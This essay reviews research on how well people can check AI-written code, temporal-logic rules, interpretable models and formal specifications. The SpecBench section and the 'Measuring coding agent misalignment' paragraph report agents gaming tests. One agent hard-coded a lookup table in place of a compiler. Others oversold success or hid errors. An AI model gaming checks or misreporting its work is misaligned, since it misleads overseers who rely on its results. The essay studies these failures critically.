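### How long reading would take

A reviewer who read 300 lines an hour without tiring, 40 hours a week and 52 weeks a year, would need about ten months to read the old version of Bun and about 21 years to read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

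This may be far too fast for someone who wants to understand unfamiliar code. Thoughtworks' *Accelerating mainframe modernization with genAI* describes a car manufacturer that needed to replace 15 million lines of COBOL, an old programming language used mainly in business. People first had to work out and document what the code did. On average, 10,000 lines took two full-time people six weeks, not counting the time of the expert who reviewed their work. That is about 21 lines per person per hour. They may have read faster than this, because some of the six weeks may have been spent waiting for experts, who were in short supply.

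| Program | Lines | Time for one person at 300 lines an hour | Time for one person at the car manufacturer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Zig | 535,496 | 1,785 hours (10 months) | 12 years |
| Bun in Rust | 780,000 | 2,600 hours (15 months) | 18 years |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 2,667 hours (15 months) | 18 years |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13,000,000 | 43,333 hours (21 years) | 300 years |

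At the faster speed, five people reading full-time could have kept up with GitHub's agents for all 14.5 weeks. So a team could have read the runtime, but that would have cancelled out much of the saving in labour. At the car manufacturer's rate, keeping up would have taken more than 60 people.

The gap between how much code is produced and how much people can read could widen. A Microsoft job advertisement for a project to replace its C and C++ code set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". At 300 lines an hour, one engineer would need over 3,300 hours to read that much, and a month has about 170 working hours. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls the target dangerously naive.

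A program made of well-separated modules is easier to understand than its line count suggests. Sumner split the Rust version of Bun into about 100 packages, averaging 7,800 lines each. Someone fixing a bug in one package can read a package of that size in 26 hours. They also need to know what the packages it uses are supposed to do, but not how they do it. This only works if the packages are really separate. The old version was a single unit, and Sumner had to untangle many circular dependencies, where two parts each needed the other, so neither could compile first.

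A program is harder to read than its line count suggests when distant parts of it affect each other. In the Zig version of Bun, for example, code for handling web connections stored the memory address of a table entry, then ran a function supplied by the user. If that function started a new request, the table could grow and move in memory, so the stored address was no longer valid and Bun could crash. To notice the bug, a reader has to consider the table, the stored address and the user's function together, but these may be thousands of lines apart, and the user's function isn't part of Bun.

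XCON's maintainers faced the same problem with far less text. At 300 lines an hour, they could have read its 6,200 ten-line rules in about five weeks, but they would still have had to consider how 19 million pairs of rules might interact. Byrnes warned that a symbolic model of the whole world could become too large to understand. Such interactions could make the model incomprehensible well before it reached his figure of a trillion parts.

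### Is local reading enough?

Nobody reads an entire operating system before switching on a computer. Engineers read the part they are working on, trust the rest to work as documented, and fix mistakes when tests or users find them. The same approach seems to have worked for Bun so far. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 2026. Sumner reports that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

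No one has read all of an operating system written by people, but somebody wrote each line and presumably understood it at the time. An engineer puzzled by a section can often find its author, or at least a colleague who has worked on it. For much AI-written code, such as that in the new Copilot runtime, there may never have been anyone who understood it.

Local reading also relies on errors coming to light. In ordinary software they often do, because programs crash and customers complain. In safety research, nobody knows the code's results in advance, so an error may look like a discovery. Suppose a team has AI agents try out many methods of training a model, and the code that scores the methods has a bug that favours some of them. The tests pass, since they check only that data moves through the program correctly. Somebody may investigate if a good method gets a bad score, but people rarely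 look for bugs when the score is what they hoped for. Running more experiments doesn't help, because the same bug affects them all, and the agents may learn to exploit it.

Some people think that improving code based on its results, without anyone understanding it, is inadequate for safety work, because if a company releases an AI system that faulty research made look safe, the first sign of the error could be serious harm. They want experts to understand at least the most important code until automatic checks are reliable. They accept that this would not be sufficient, since a trained model's behaviour can't be predicted from the code that trained it. Their demand may be practical, because the code that calculates a score is often short, and a team could read it carefully while relying on tests for the rest.

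Automatic checks seem to get less reliable as programs grow. SpecBench, a benchmark for AI coding agents, compares their programs' scores on tests used during development with their scores on tests held back until afterwards. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grows by about 27 percentage points each time the code becomes ten times longer. Most failures came from unusual cases or features that interacted badly, rather than from deliberate attempts to exploit the tests.

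People who don't read the code may instead rely on an AI system's description of it, which can also be wrong. The car manufacturer tried using generative AI to document its COBOL before it hired Thoughtworks, and its experts judged the results only 60% accurate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that an agent oversold its success to users in 34.7% of the transcripts from one collection and 5.7% from another, for example by declaring an unfinished task complete or hiding an error. An AI model made these judgements, and people checked a sample.

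### How well developers judge code they do read

Human review can filter AI-written code. Over ten months, an AI agent opened 878 pull requests for the central libraries and runtime of .NET, Microsoft's software platform, and the maintainers merged 535 of them. The agent opened about three a day, which is manageable for a large project. But these figures don't measure how well the reviewers understood what they merged, or how many mistakes they missed.

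*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a small controlled experiment in which fifteen professional developers judged whether AI-written code for short benchmark problems was correct. They were right about 40% of the time with ordinary reviewing and 84% of the time with the help of a tool called TiCoder, and they found the work less tiring with the tool.

TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the developer for the correct result instead of explaining the code. Suppose the task is to find the elements that two lists share. The developer might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the answer is no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps the repeated 2.

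The study had only fifteen participants, and the benchmark problems were much simpler than a real codebase. But the programs were short enough to read in full, and the developers still misjudged most of them until they had a few concrete examples to consider. The table's rate of 300 lines an hour may therefore be optimistic in another way, because people can read a line without noticing what is wrong with it.

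## People asked to check readable rules and models

The developers who tested TiCoder misjudged most of the short programs they reviewed without its help. Rules for robots can also be hard to check, even though many are only a line or two long and translate directly into English. Unlike a program, which usually does one particular thing in each situation, a rule leaves the robot free to do anything the rule doesn't forbid. Anyone who approves a rule therefore approves every plan it permits, including plans they didn't think of.

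### Reaching the flag and staying there

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position or its distance from an obstacle. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, for example "the distance to the nearest opponent is more than 1". "And", "or" and "not" combine these statements, and two main operators add time:

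- G[*a*, *b*], or "always", means that a statement is true at every moment from *a* to *b*.
- F[*a*, *b*], or "eventually", means that a statement is true at one or more moments from *a* to *b*.

Suppose a blue robot is playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, it has to fetch a flag and bring it back to its home region without coming within one cell of a red opponent. Somebody proposes this rule:

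F[0, 10](at the flag) and G[0, 30](distance to red > 1)

In English, the rule is that the robot must reach the flag within 10 steps and always avoid red. It sounds sensible but omits going home.

| Plan (always avoiding red) | Does the rule permit it? | Does blue win? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flag at step 8 and bring it home by step 16 | yes | yes |
| Reach the flag at step 8 and stay there | yes | no |
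| Reach the flag at step 12 and bring it home by step 20 | no | yes |

The plan in the middle row shows that readers should not approve the rule, but a reader who pictures the plan in the top row probably will.

The obvious repair is to add F[0, 20](at home). If the robot starts at home, however, this changes nothing, because the robot is already at home at step 0 and has met the new requirement before it moves. A version that works puts one operator inside the other:

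F[0, 10](at the flag and F[0, 10](at home))

The inner window starts when the robot is at the flag, so the robot must now get home within 10 steps of being there. The repaired rule is harder to read than the faulty one, and the two versions of "eventually at home" look very similar.

### Sixty-two people, thirty rules each

At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can judge rules like these. They recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic and formal verification. The participants learned the game and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 rules, drawn at random from a set of 60, alongside a map of the starting positions. There were three possible answers:

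- the rule is valid, because blue wins under every plan it permits;
- the rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it (the flag might be 15 steps away when the rule allows 10);
- the rule is invalid, because it permits a plan under which blue loses.

Participants saw some rules presented as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The rules had 17 to 49 symbols, and the red opponents never moved.

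On average, people judged 45% of the rules correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so a person who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards approval. More often than not, they judged valid rules correctly and misjudged rules that permitted a loss. In both cases, the gap between right and wrong answers was large by the usual statistical standards. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This method gives the right answer for a valid rule but the wrong one for the flag rule above.

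Participants preferred the English text, but neither it nor the trees led to significantly better answers than the formulas, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. The complexity of a rule had no significant effect either. But the rules covered a narrow range of complexity, and the results showed a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex rules, so the experiment gives little reason to think that length doesn't matter.

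Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew the field were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. With only 13 people, the study could have missed a modest difference, but if the result holds more generally, a company can't tell which approvals to double-check by asking its expert how sure they are. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

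### Claims that nobody had tested

Siu and colleagues also looked at whether earlier research had good reason to call such rules interpretable. In a database search covering 2012 to 2022, they found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic. Three cited relevant social science research, but none applied that research in its proposed method. None of the 25 had tested its claim on people other than its authors.

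They quote one rule that a research team learned from data. If *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then *v*ᵧ must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490; otherwise *y* must drop below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Most people could follow how the parts combine, but to judge whether the rule is any good, they would also need to know what the three quantities measure and what is supposed to happen around time 470.

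Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. All the participants were new to the task, whereas an operator with years of experience with a robot would have some idea of how its rules tend to fail. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer and lost nothing by approving a dangerous rule, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose job depended on the answer. On the other hand, real robots mostly need longer rules than those in the experiment, and their surroundings move.

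### What trained readers can do

Earlier experiments gave better results, but their participants had training and their questions were smaller. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who knew Z, a notation for specifying software with logic and set theory. On average, they had used it for more than four years. In one of the four experiments, they had to draw conclusions from if-then rules, such as this one for a nuclear reactor:

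- If the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the reactor's status is not "OK".
- The status is not "OK". What can you say about the temperature?

The correct answer is "nothing". It is tempting to answer that the temperature is too high, but the status could have changed for some other reason. Participants got 90% of the questions right when the rules were about realistic systems like this one, and 79% when they were about coloured shapes. In other experiments in the series, the abstract versions were sometimes easier.

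Expertise was the best predictor of a correct answer. In the statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to their results, an expert has a 92% chance of correctly answering a question like the reactor one, and a novice has a 65% chance. Checking a whole rule can take many such steps. If it took ten and mistakes were independent, the expert would get all ten right only 41% of the time.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, gave 25 students on a Z course several kinds of questions. The students did worst on operations whose definitions left out some situations, such as an "add" operation that didn't cover every case in which somebody might use it. The flag rule has a similar fault, since everything in it is reasonable but it leaves something out.

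In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL that has "always" and "eventually" but no numerical time windows. They started the project after a speaker at a talk on robot planning made a mistake while introducing LTL and the audience didn't spot it. The table gives results for the 57 students in one year of a logic course and for 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

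| Study | Readers | Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | students | understand mathematical symbols in Z | 89% |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | students | understand a single if-then statement | 83% |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | students | understand one if-then statement inside another | 66% |
| Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer | students | understand an incomplete operation | 63% |
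| Greenman and colleagues | students | translate LTL into English | 77% |
| Greenman and colleagues | researchers | translate LTL into English | 85% |
| Greenman and colleagues | students | translate English into LTL | 53% |
| Greenman and colleagues | researchers | translate English into LTL | 72% |

One task was to write an LTL formula for a red light that comes on in a single state, which can be the first or any later one. A typical wrong answer was

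eventually(Red and after(always(not Red))),

where "after" refers to the next state. It seems to match: at some point the light is on, and from the next state it stays off. But a light that flashes five times and then goes off for good also satisfies the formula, because "eventually" can refer to the fifth flash. The people who wrote it apparently took "eventually" to mean "the first time". Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this kind of mistake.

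People may do better with ready-made patterns, such as "whenever A happens, B must follow". Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 participants write compliance rules in one of three languages, and the rules built from named patterns were more often correct than those in linear temporal logic. As with the robot Karel's actions, a person had chosen the patterns and given them meaningful names. But the participants wrote rules rather than checking existing ones. Even if patterns make each requirement clearer, a reader may not notice that another requirement is missing.

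These results probably differ from the 45% at Lincoln Laboratory mainly because the studies asked different questions. Greenman's participants had to explain a formula or decide whether one sequence of states satisfied it, while Siu's had to consider every plan that a formula allowed. Yet when Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data, even those participants seemed to have more trouble recognising sequences that broke a formula than sequences that satisfied it.

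### Drawing the plans

If people approve bad rules because they don't consider enough plans, making them produce plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 new participants, again at Lincoln Laboratory. They simplified the game so that blue won by reaching a target within 30 steps while keeping away from red. Each participant judged ten rules, with only "valid" and "invalid" as possible answers. The rules were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols.

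One group only read the rules. The other two groups had to draw paths on the map before they answered. They had to draw three winning paths that followed a rule to call it valid, or one losing path that followed it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

| Group | Participants | Gave up | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
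| Drawing paths | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with software checks | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Drawing nearly doubled the time, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The accuracy and time figures exclude people who gave up, and the table excludes four participants who did the task while thinking aloud.

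In the group without software checks, 34% of the paths participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to follow, so some participants had misunderstood what the rule permitted. Participants could also understand a rule and still misjudge it. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who didn't to have drawn paths that followed it. They had found three good plans, as the instructions required, but missed the bad plan that the rule also allowed.

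One participant described a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the target in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes for a living, might be better at this than experts in logic. They also suggest having software generate paths that only just satisfy the rule, since those are most likely to go against its purpose.

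A computer could have answered every question in both experiments, because winning a game is easy to define. Hurley and colleagues used winning to stand in for aims that are hard to define, such as completing a task safely or watching out for nearby cyclists. People are needed to check rules against aims like these, and they would presumably find that harder than answering the questions about the game.

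### One bedroom and three bathrooms

People often want to see how a prediction formula works so they can tell when to overrule it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the formula helps, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two facts about the apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and some saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-fact and eight-fact models gave nearly the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what was on the screen. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned about 250 people to each of the four displays and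 another 252 to a group with no model.

The simplest visible model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. These weights are sensible enough for ordinary apartments, but the researchers also invented one with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, nearly as much as it would have added for doubling the floor area. A person who can see the weights has enough information to notice that the prediction is far too high.

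People who saw the two-fact model's weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see either model's weights corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom error |
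|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original version | people corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | people corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | people made their own estimate before they saw the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about unusual apartments | people corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

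Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possible explanation is that people in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed more accurately, which for this apartment meant guessing higher, and this may have raised their own estimates. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and still found the effect, which favours the distraction explanation. The results with the warning also fit it, although the warning both pointed out the unusual layout and told people to take it into account.

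The participants were members of the public making one kind of prediction, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The researchers also point out that their own work depended on transparency. They knew that an apartment with too many bathrooms would fool the model because they had read its weights. So transparency can help someone who is looking for flaws but fail to help, or even hinder, someone who uses the model for routine decisions and has to notice flaws along the way. An auditor is better placed than a routine user, provided they treat the job as a search for failures.

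### Does AI help people check?

Researchers are looking for ways to check the many formal specifications that AI tools now write. Some tools automatically compare a specification with the original request. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one AI model translates the specification back into English and another judges whether it matches the original request. Other tools are meant to help human readers, but there is little evidence so far about how well people judge specifications with them.

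Careful human reading does find mistakes. For *AuXSpec* (2026), an author experienced in Lean reviewed 300 programming problems and their formal specifications without consulting an AI model. The review found 21 of the 22 problems in which the team confirmed errors. Attempts to prove things about the specifications found largely different errors. Of 14 problems with faulty specifications, both methods caught three, and the proof attempts caught two that the reviewer had passed. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed.

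Several recent studies of AI assistance did not measure how well people check specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as helpful for understanding programs as the reference versions. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding, since the Lincoln Laboratory participants liked the English text best but were no more accurate with it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students succeeded at 85.7% of verification tasks with an AI tool, a clear improvement on working by hand. But they were writing specifications, and the exercises came with tests that passed only if the specification was right. Someone deciding whether an unfamiliar rule is safe usually has no such tests.

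*LeanSide* (2026) comes closer. Students write a proof in ordinary language, and the system translates it into formal mathematics and then back into English. In 23 two-hour sessions, the researchers asked students whether the English version represented what they had meant. This may suit proofs, since the students know what they were trying to write and can recognise a distortion. It would help less with the flag rule, because a reader can agree with every word of an accurate translation, "Reach the flag within 10 steps and always avoid red", without thinking of the journey home.

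Another approach is to avoid showing people the formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and answers questions in plain language, and the system works out an LTL rule from the answers. TiCoder does something similar for programs. For the flag game, the question might be whether the robot may walk to the flag and stay there. Anyone who knows the game can answer that quickly, without training in logic. The LTL method has not yet been tested with human users, who will sometimes give wrong answers, and it still needs to be extended to larger formulas. It also depends on the system choosing the right examples, because a person can only reject the plans the system shows them.

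## Programs that meet the written requirement and miss the intended one

The specification "Reach the flag within 10 steps and always avoid red" does not require a return trip, even if the people who wrote it wanted one. This difference between the written requirement and the intended one is called a specification gap. People who write a program themselves often fill such gaps without noticing, because they know what the program is for. A synthesizer may return any program that meets the written requirement, including programs that nobody would think of writing by hand. A test suite usually excludes more unintended programs than a handful of examples does, and a formal specification can exclude still more, but some may remain.

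### The shortest program that fits

Suppose a user wants to reformat names and gives a synthesizer two examples. "Ada Lovelace" should become "Lovelace, A." and "Alan Turing" should become "Turing, A.". This program fits both:

```
if the name is "Ada Lovelace": return "Lovelace, A."
if the name is "Alan Turing":  return "Turing, A."
otherwise:                     return nothing
```

A lookup table that stores the output for each example name fits every example but is useless for any other name. Somebody could write such a table for any consistent set of examples, so a perfect fit alone is no evidence that a program does what the user wants.

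Many synthesizers, DreamCoder among them, therefore prefer short programs. A table needs another line for every example, while a general rule stays the same length, so with enough examples the rule is shorter. There is also a statistical reason. Only about 2.1 million programs can be written in 20 bits or fewer. If one of them is wrong for at least 10% of names, the chance that it gets 200 randomly chosen examples right is at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Even if all 2.1 million programs were that bad, the chance that any of them would fit all 200 examples is at most

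2.1 million × 0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0015.

So it is very likely that any program this short that fits the examples is right for more than 90% of names. There are about 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits, and a similar guarantee for them requires about 330 examples. A lookup table for 200 names would need thousands of bits, so the argument gives no reason to trust the table.

The guarantee depends on having many examples, chosen in the same way as the names the program will meet later. With only two, the shortest program may well be wrong:

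| Program | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Grace Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| last word, then ", A." | Lovelace, A. | Turing, A. | Hopper, A. |
| last word, then a comma, the first letter of the name and a full stop | Lovelace, A. | Turing, A. | Hopper, G. |

The program in the first row is shorter because writing a fixed "A" takes less code than extracting a letter. Adding Grace Hopper to the examples would rule it out. The other program turns "Ludwig van Beethoven" into "Beethoven, L.", but none of the examples shows whether the user would prefer "van Beethoven, L.". If the designer of the programming language includes a built-in operation for initials, the right program becomes about as short as the wrong one.

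### Repairs that delete the feature

Automatic program repair uses a test suite as its requirement. A repair tool starts with a program that fails at least one test, tries many small changes, and accepts a change if the program then passes every test. GenProg's developers reported that the tool fixed 55 of 105 defects in programs such as PHP and Wireshark.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches generated by GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

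| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that give the right output on every test | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of those, patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Most of GenProg's patches did not produce the right output on the tests used to validate them. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not whether the image it produced was correct. For PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

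Of the 110 patches that actually passed the tests, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of the program or making it stop early. Some of the defects involved a faulty safety check. The test suite included a harmless input that the check wrongly rejected, but no dangerous input that it had to reject, so deleting the check made the failing test pass without breaking any others. In libtiff, this reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code. Other patches removed or damaged ordinary features that the tests hardly used.

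Qi and colleagues then built a deliberately crude tool called Kali, which can only delete code or make the program skip it. Kali found patches that passed every test for 27 of the 105 defects, and correct patches for three. GenProg found patches that passed every test for 18 defects, and correct patches for two.

The researchers could discover all this because the patches were readable code. They worked out what each patch did in context, and they had a test that exposed the fault in each wrong one. It would be much harder to discover that a change to a neural network's weights had removed a safety check. But developers in an earlier study had worked with some of these patches, and Qi and colleagues saw no indication that any of them had noticed the patches were wrong. The developers answered questions about maintaining the patched code as accurately as they did for human-written fixes, and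 with less effort. The questions were about maintenance, and deleting part of a program often makes the rest easier to follow.

Better tests did not make GenProg produce correct patches. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts and added tests for the faults they had found, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. The changes GenProg could make included few correct patches, so better tests could only reject the wrong ones.

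Later work found similar problems elsewhere. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019) describes an experiment on 998 bugs that used one set of tests to create patches and another to judge them. The patches often broke functions that the first set barely tested, though test suites that exercised more of the program led to better patches. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020), a Java version of Kali found patches for 52 failing builds, of which two were correct. In 24 of the 52 cases, the tests did not check the program's behaviour thoroughly enough. One patch deleted a line that added a header to a web request, and the test passed because it checked only the status code of the reply.

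### A compiler that could not compile

Unlike GenProg, which could rarely have produced the right repair, language models can often write the right program. The SpecBench benchmark still gives reason to doubt that they satisfy tests by doing the task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) created the benchmark and gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test needs both in a single query. The written description of each task already requires such combinations, so a program that fully meets it should pass both sets.

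The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its search. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest in the study had one. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap.

In one run, the task was to write a C compiler. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the right output for each visible test program, then stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had already produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting for shorter programs would also have favored the table, because there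 were too few tests to make it longer than a real compiler. Anyone who read even part of the file could have seen the problem.

In a more typical failure, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", meaning that the agent scores well without achieving the aim behind the score. But an agent that tries to build what was intended and can't make the features work together produces the same gap. When the researchers added tests that combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had mostly lacked information on that task. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly moved on several others, probably because the combinations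 were hard to get right.

Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which additional reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark on which language model judges detected cheating better than hidden tests did. If the judges relied on reading the solutions, this is evidence that explicit code is valuable, since hidden tests can only check what the code does.

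### Sorting a list, one condition at a time

A proof can also succeed because the requirement is too weak. Amster and Baker give the example of a request to sort a list, which somebody formalizes as "the output is in increasing order". In symbols, for all positions *i* < *j*,

output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list provably meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification needs a second condition that connects the output to the input, but it is easy to choose one that is still too weak. The table shows what can happen to the list [3, 1, 3].

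| Specification | Unwanted program that meets it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | return an empty list | [ ] |
| The output is in order and contains the same values as the input | sort, but drop repeats | [1, 3] |
| The output is in order and contains each value as many times as the input does | try every arrangement until one is in order | [1, 3, 3] |

The last specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. For a list of numbers, this determines the output, because there is only one way to put given numbers in order. It doesn't determine how the program finds that output. A program could try arrangements one at a time until it found the sorted one, and a proof that it sorts correctly would be valid. But a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a computer that tried a billion a second could take 77 years to sort it.

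A sorting specification can leave more unstated when the list contains records. If a hospital sorts patients by urgency, the specification permits any order among equally urgent patients, but the staff may expect those who arrived first to stay first. The program might also overwrite the original list or send a copy to another computer, unless the specification or the language prevents it. Some proofs show only that the result is correct if the program finishes, so a program that runs forever also meets that requirement. Whoever writes the specification can add conditions to rule out these behaviors, but only the ones they think of.

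### Too lax and too strict

A specification can also be too strict and reject results that satisfy the request. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of error with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. The program should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. The specification has one condition for the inputs the program must handle and another for the outputs that count as correct.

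| Condition | Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| input, too strict | every number must be larger than the one before | excludes the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| input, too lax | only the length of the list matters | admits the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] |
| output, too strict | the result must be a position in the list | rejects −1 when the program looks for 24 |
| output, too lax | the result may be any position where the number occurs | accepts 3 as the first position of 20, which is 1 |

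The dangerous mistakes are an output condition that is too lax, because a wrong program can then pass verification, and an input condition that is too strict, because the proof then does not cover inputs that will occur in practice. The opposite mistakes mostly waste work, because a correct program may fail verification. They can do harm indirectly if somebody then weakens the specification to make the proof succeed.

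Agarwal and colleagues tested how well AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agents read each problem in English and wrote both conditions for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The researchers extended Verus to run specifications on particular inputs and outputs, and checked each specification against about 234 cases on average. Many of the cases came from contestants, who try to break each other's programs by finding inputs that the official tests missed. A specification succeeded only if it gave the right answer in every case.

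| Model | Specifications that accept everything they should | Specifications that also reject everything they should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should also accepted something they should have rejected. Three models with downloadable weights succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5% of problems, but many of their specifications failed because of notation errors that a verifier would reject at once. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. Newer models may well do better.

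GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification and asked it to write an ordinary Python program for each. It solved 153. When they asked it to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that were wrong but free of notation errors.

### Perfect scores for a promise about nothing

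Researchers need good measures of specification quality to find and correct such mistakes. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on 350 tasks in Lean. The simplest is whether Lean accepts the specification as well-formed, but a well-formed specification can still be wrong, as "return an empty list" is when the task calls for something else. Between 85% and 96% of attempts passed this check on one of the paper's two collections of tasks, depending on how the researchers prompted and corrected the model.

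The researchers also wrote small specifications with known faults to test which measures would detect them. The task was to take any whole number *x* and return a larger number *y*. For each of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, they used two correct and two incorrect outputs.

| Input condition | Output condition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
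| any *x* | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| any *x* | *y* ≥ *x* | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| any *x* | *y* = *x* + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| no *x* at all | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The specification in the bottom row has perfect scores for its outputs, but every program meets it because it sets no requirement for any input. An evaluation that scored only outputs would rate it as highly as the correct specification.

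The study couldn't measure how often AI models make this mistake, because it did not test which inputs their specifications covered. It did test outputs, and 469 of 756 attempts on one collection of tasks did not pass. The evaluation software had errors in at least 357 of those 469 cases, so those attempts may or may not have been correct.

Even the reference specifications that benchmarks treat as correct can be faulty. Nair and colleagues discuss one for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h*. It should require the result to be 0 if *a* is 0, and twice the result divided by *a* to equal *h* otherwise. But the condition "if *a* is 0" applies to the whole formula, so the specification does not constrain the result when *a* is not 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, an area of 999 satisfies it.

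### Translating back without seeing the request

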